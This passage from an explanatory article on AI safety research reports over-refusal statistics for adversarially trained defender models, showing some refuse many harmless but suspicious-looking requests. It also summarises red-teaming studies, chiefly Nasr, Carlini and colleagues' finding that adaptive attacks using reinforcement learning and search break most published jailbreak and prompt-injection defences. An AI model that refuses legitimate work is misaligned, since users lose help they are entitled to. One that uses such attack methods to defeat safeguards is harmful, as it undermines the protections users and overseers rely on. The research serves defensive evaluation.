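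Including harmless requests in training makes models less likely to refuse legitimate requests, but doesn't always solve the problem. AdvGame's version of Meta's Llama model answered 69.9% of harmless requests that look suspicious, down from 98.8%. With AdvGRPO, training against the larger attacker made the defender safer but lowered this share from 99.2% to 88.8%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and that its safety gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

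### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Most of the defence scores above come from fixed collections of prompts, which, like B-line and Meander, don't adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show that such tests can be poor evidence that a defence works. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, using reinforcement learning, other search methods and human testers. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

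Nasr and colleagues broke two defences that add protective wording to the model's instructions. These defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. An attacker trained with GRPO succeeded 98% of the time against another defence of this type. The researchers also broke defences that relied on training against known attacks. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

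Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop casual attackers, but the researchers argue that a few days of rented computing time is too low a barrier to count as real security.

The jointly trained defenders have passed some adaptive tests. Two standard methods that repeatedly revise a readable prompt succeeded 45.0% and 48.8% of the time against the original AdvGame model, and 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against the trained one. A method that searches for strings of meaningless text still succeeded 25.3% of the time, but Paulus and colleagues had limited their defence to readable attacks. Self-RedTeam did much worse against an attacker that plans a whole conversation, whose success rate fell only from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter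 model and from 76% to 66% on the larger one.

These attack methods were not designed for the defences they faced. Paulus and colleagues also tested AdvGame with its own attacker, which succeeded on 11.3% of goals with ten attempts at each. But the defender had trained against that attacker, so a new attacker trained against the finished defender might succeed more often.
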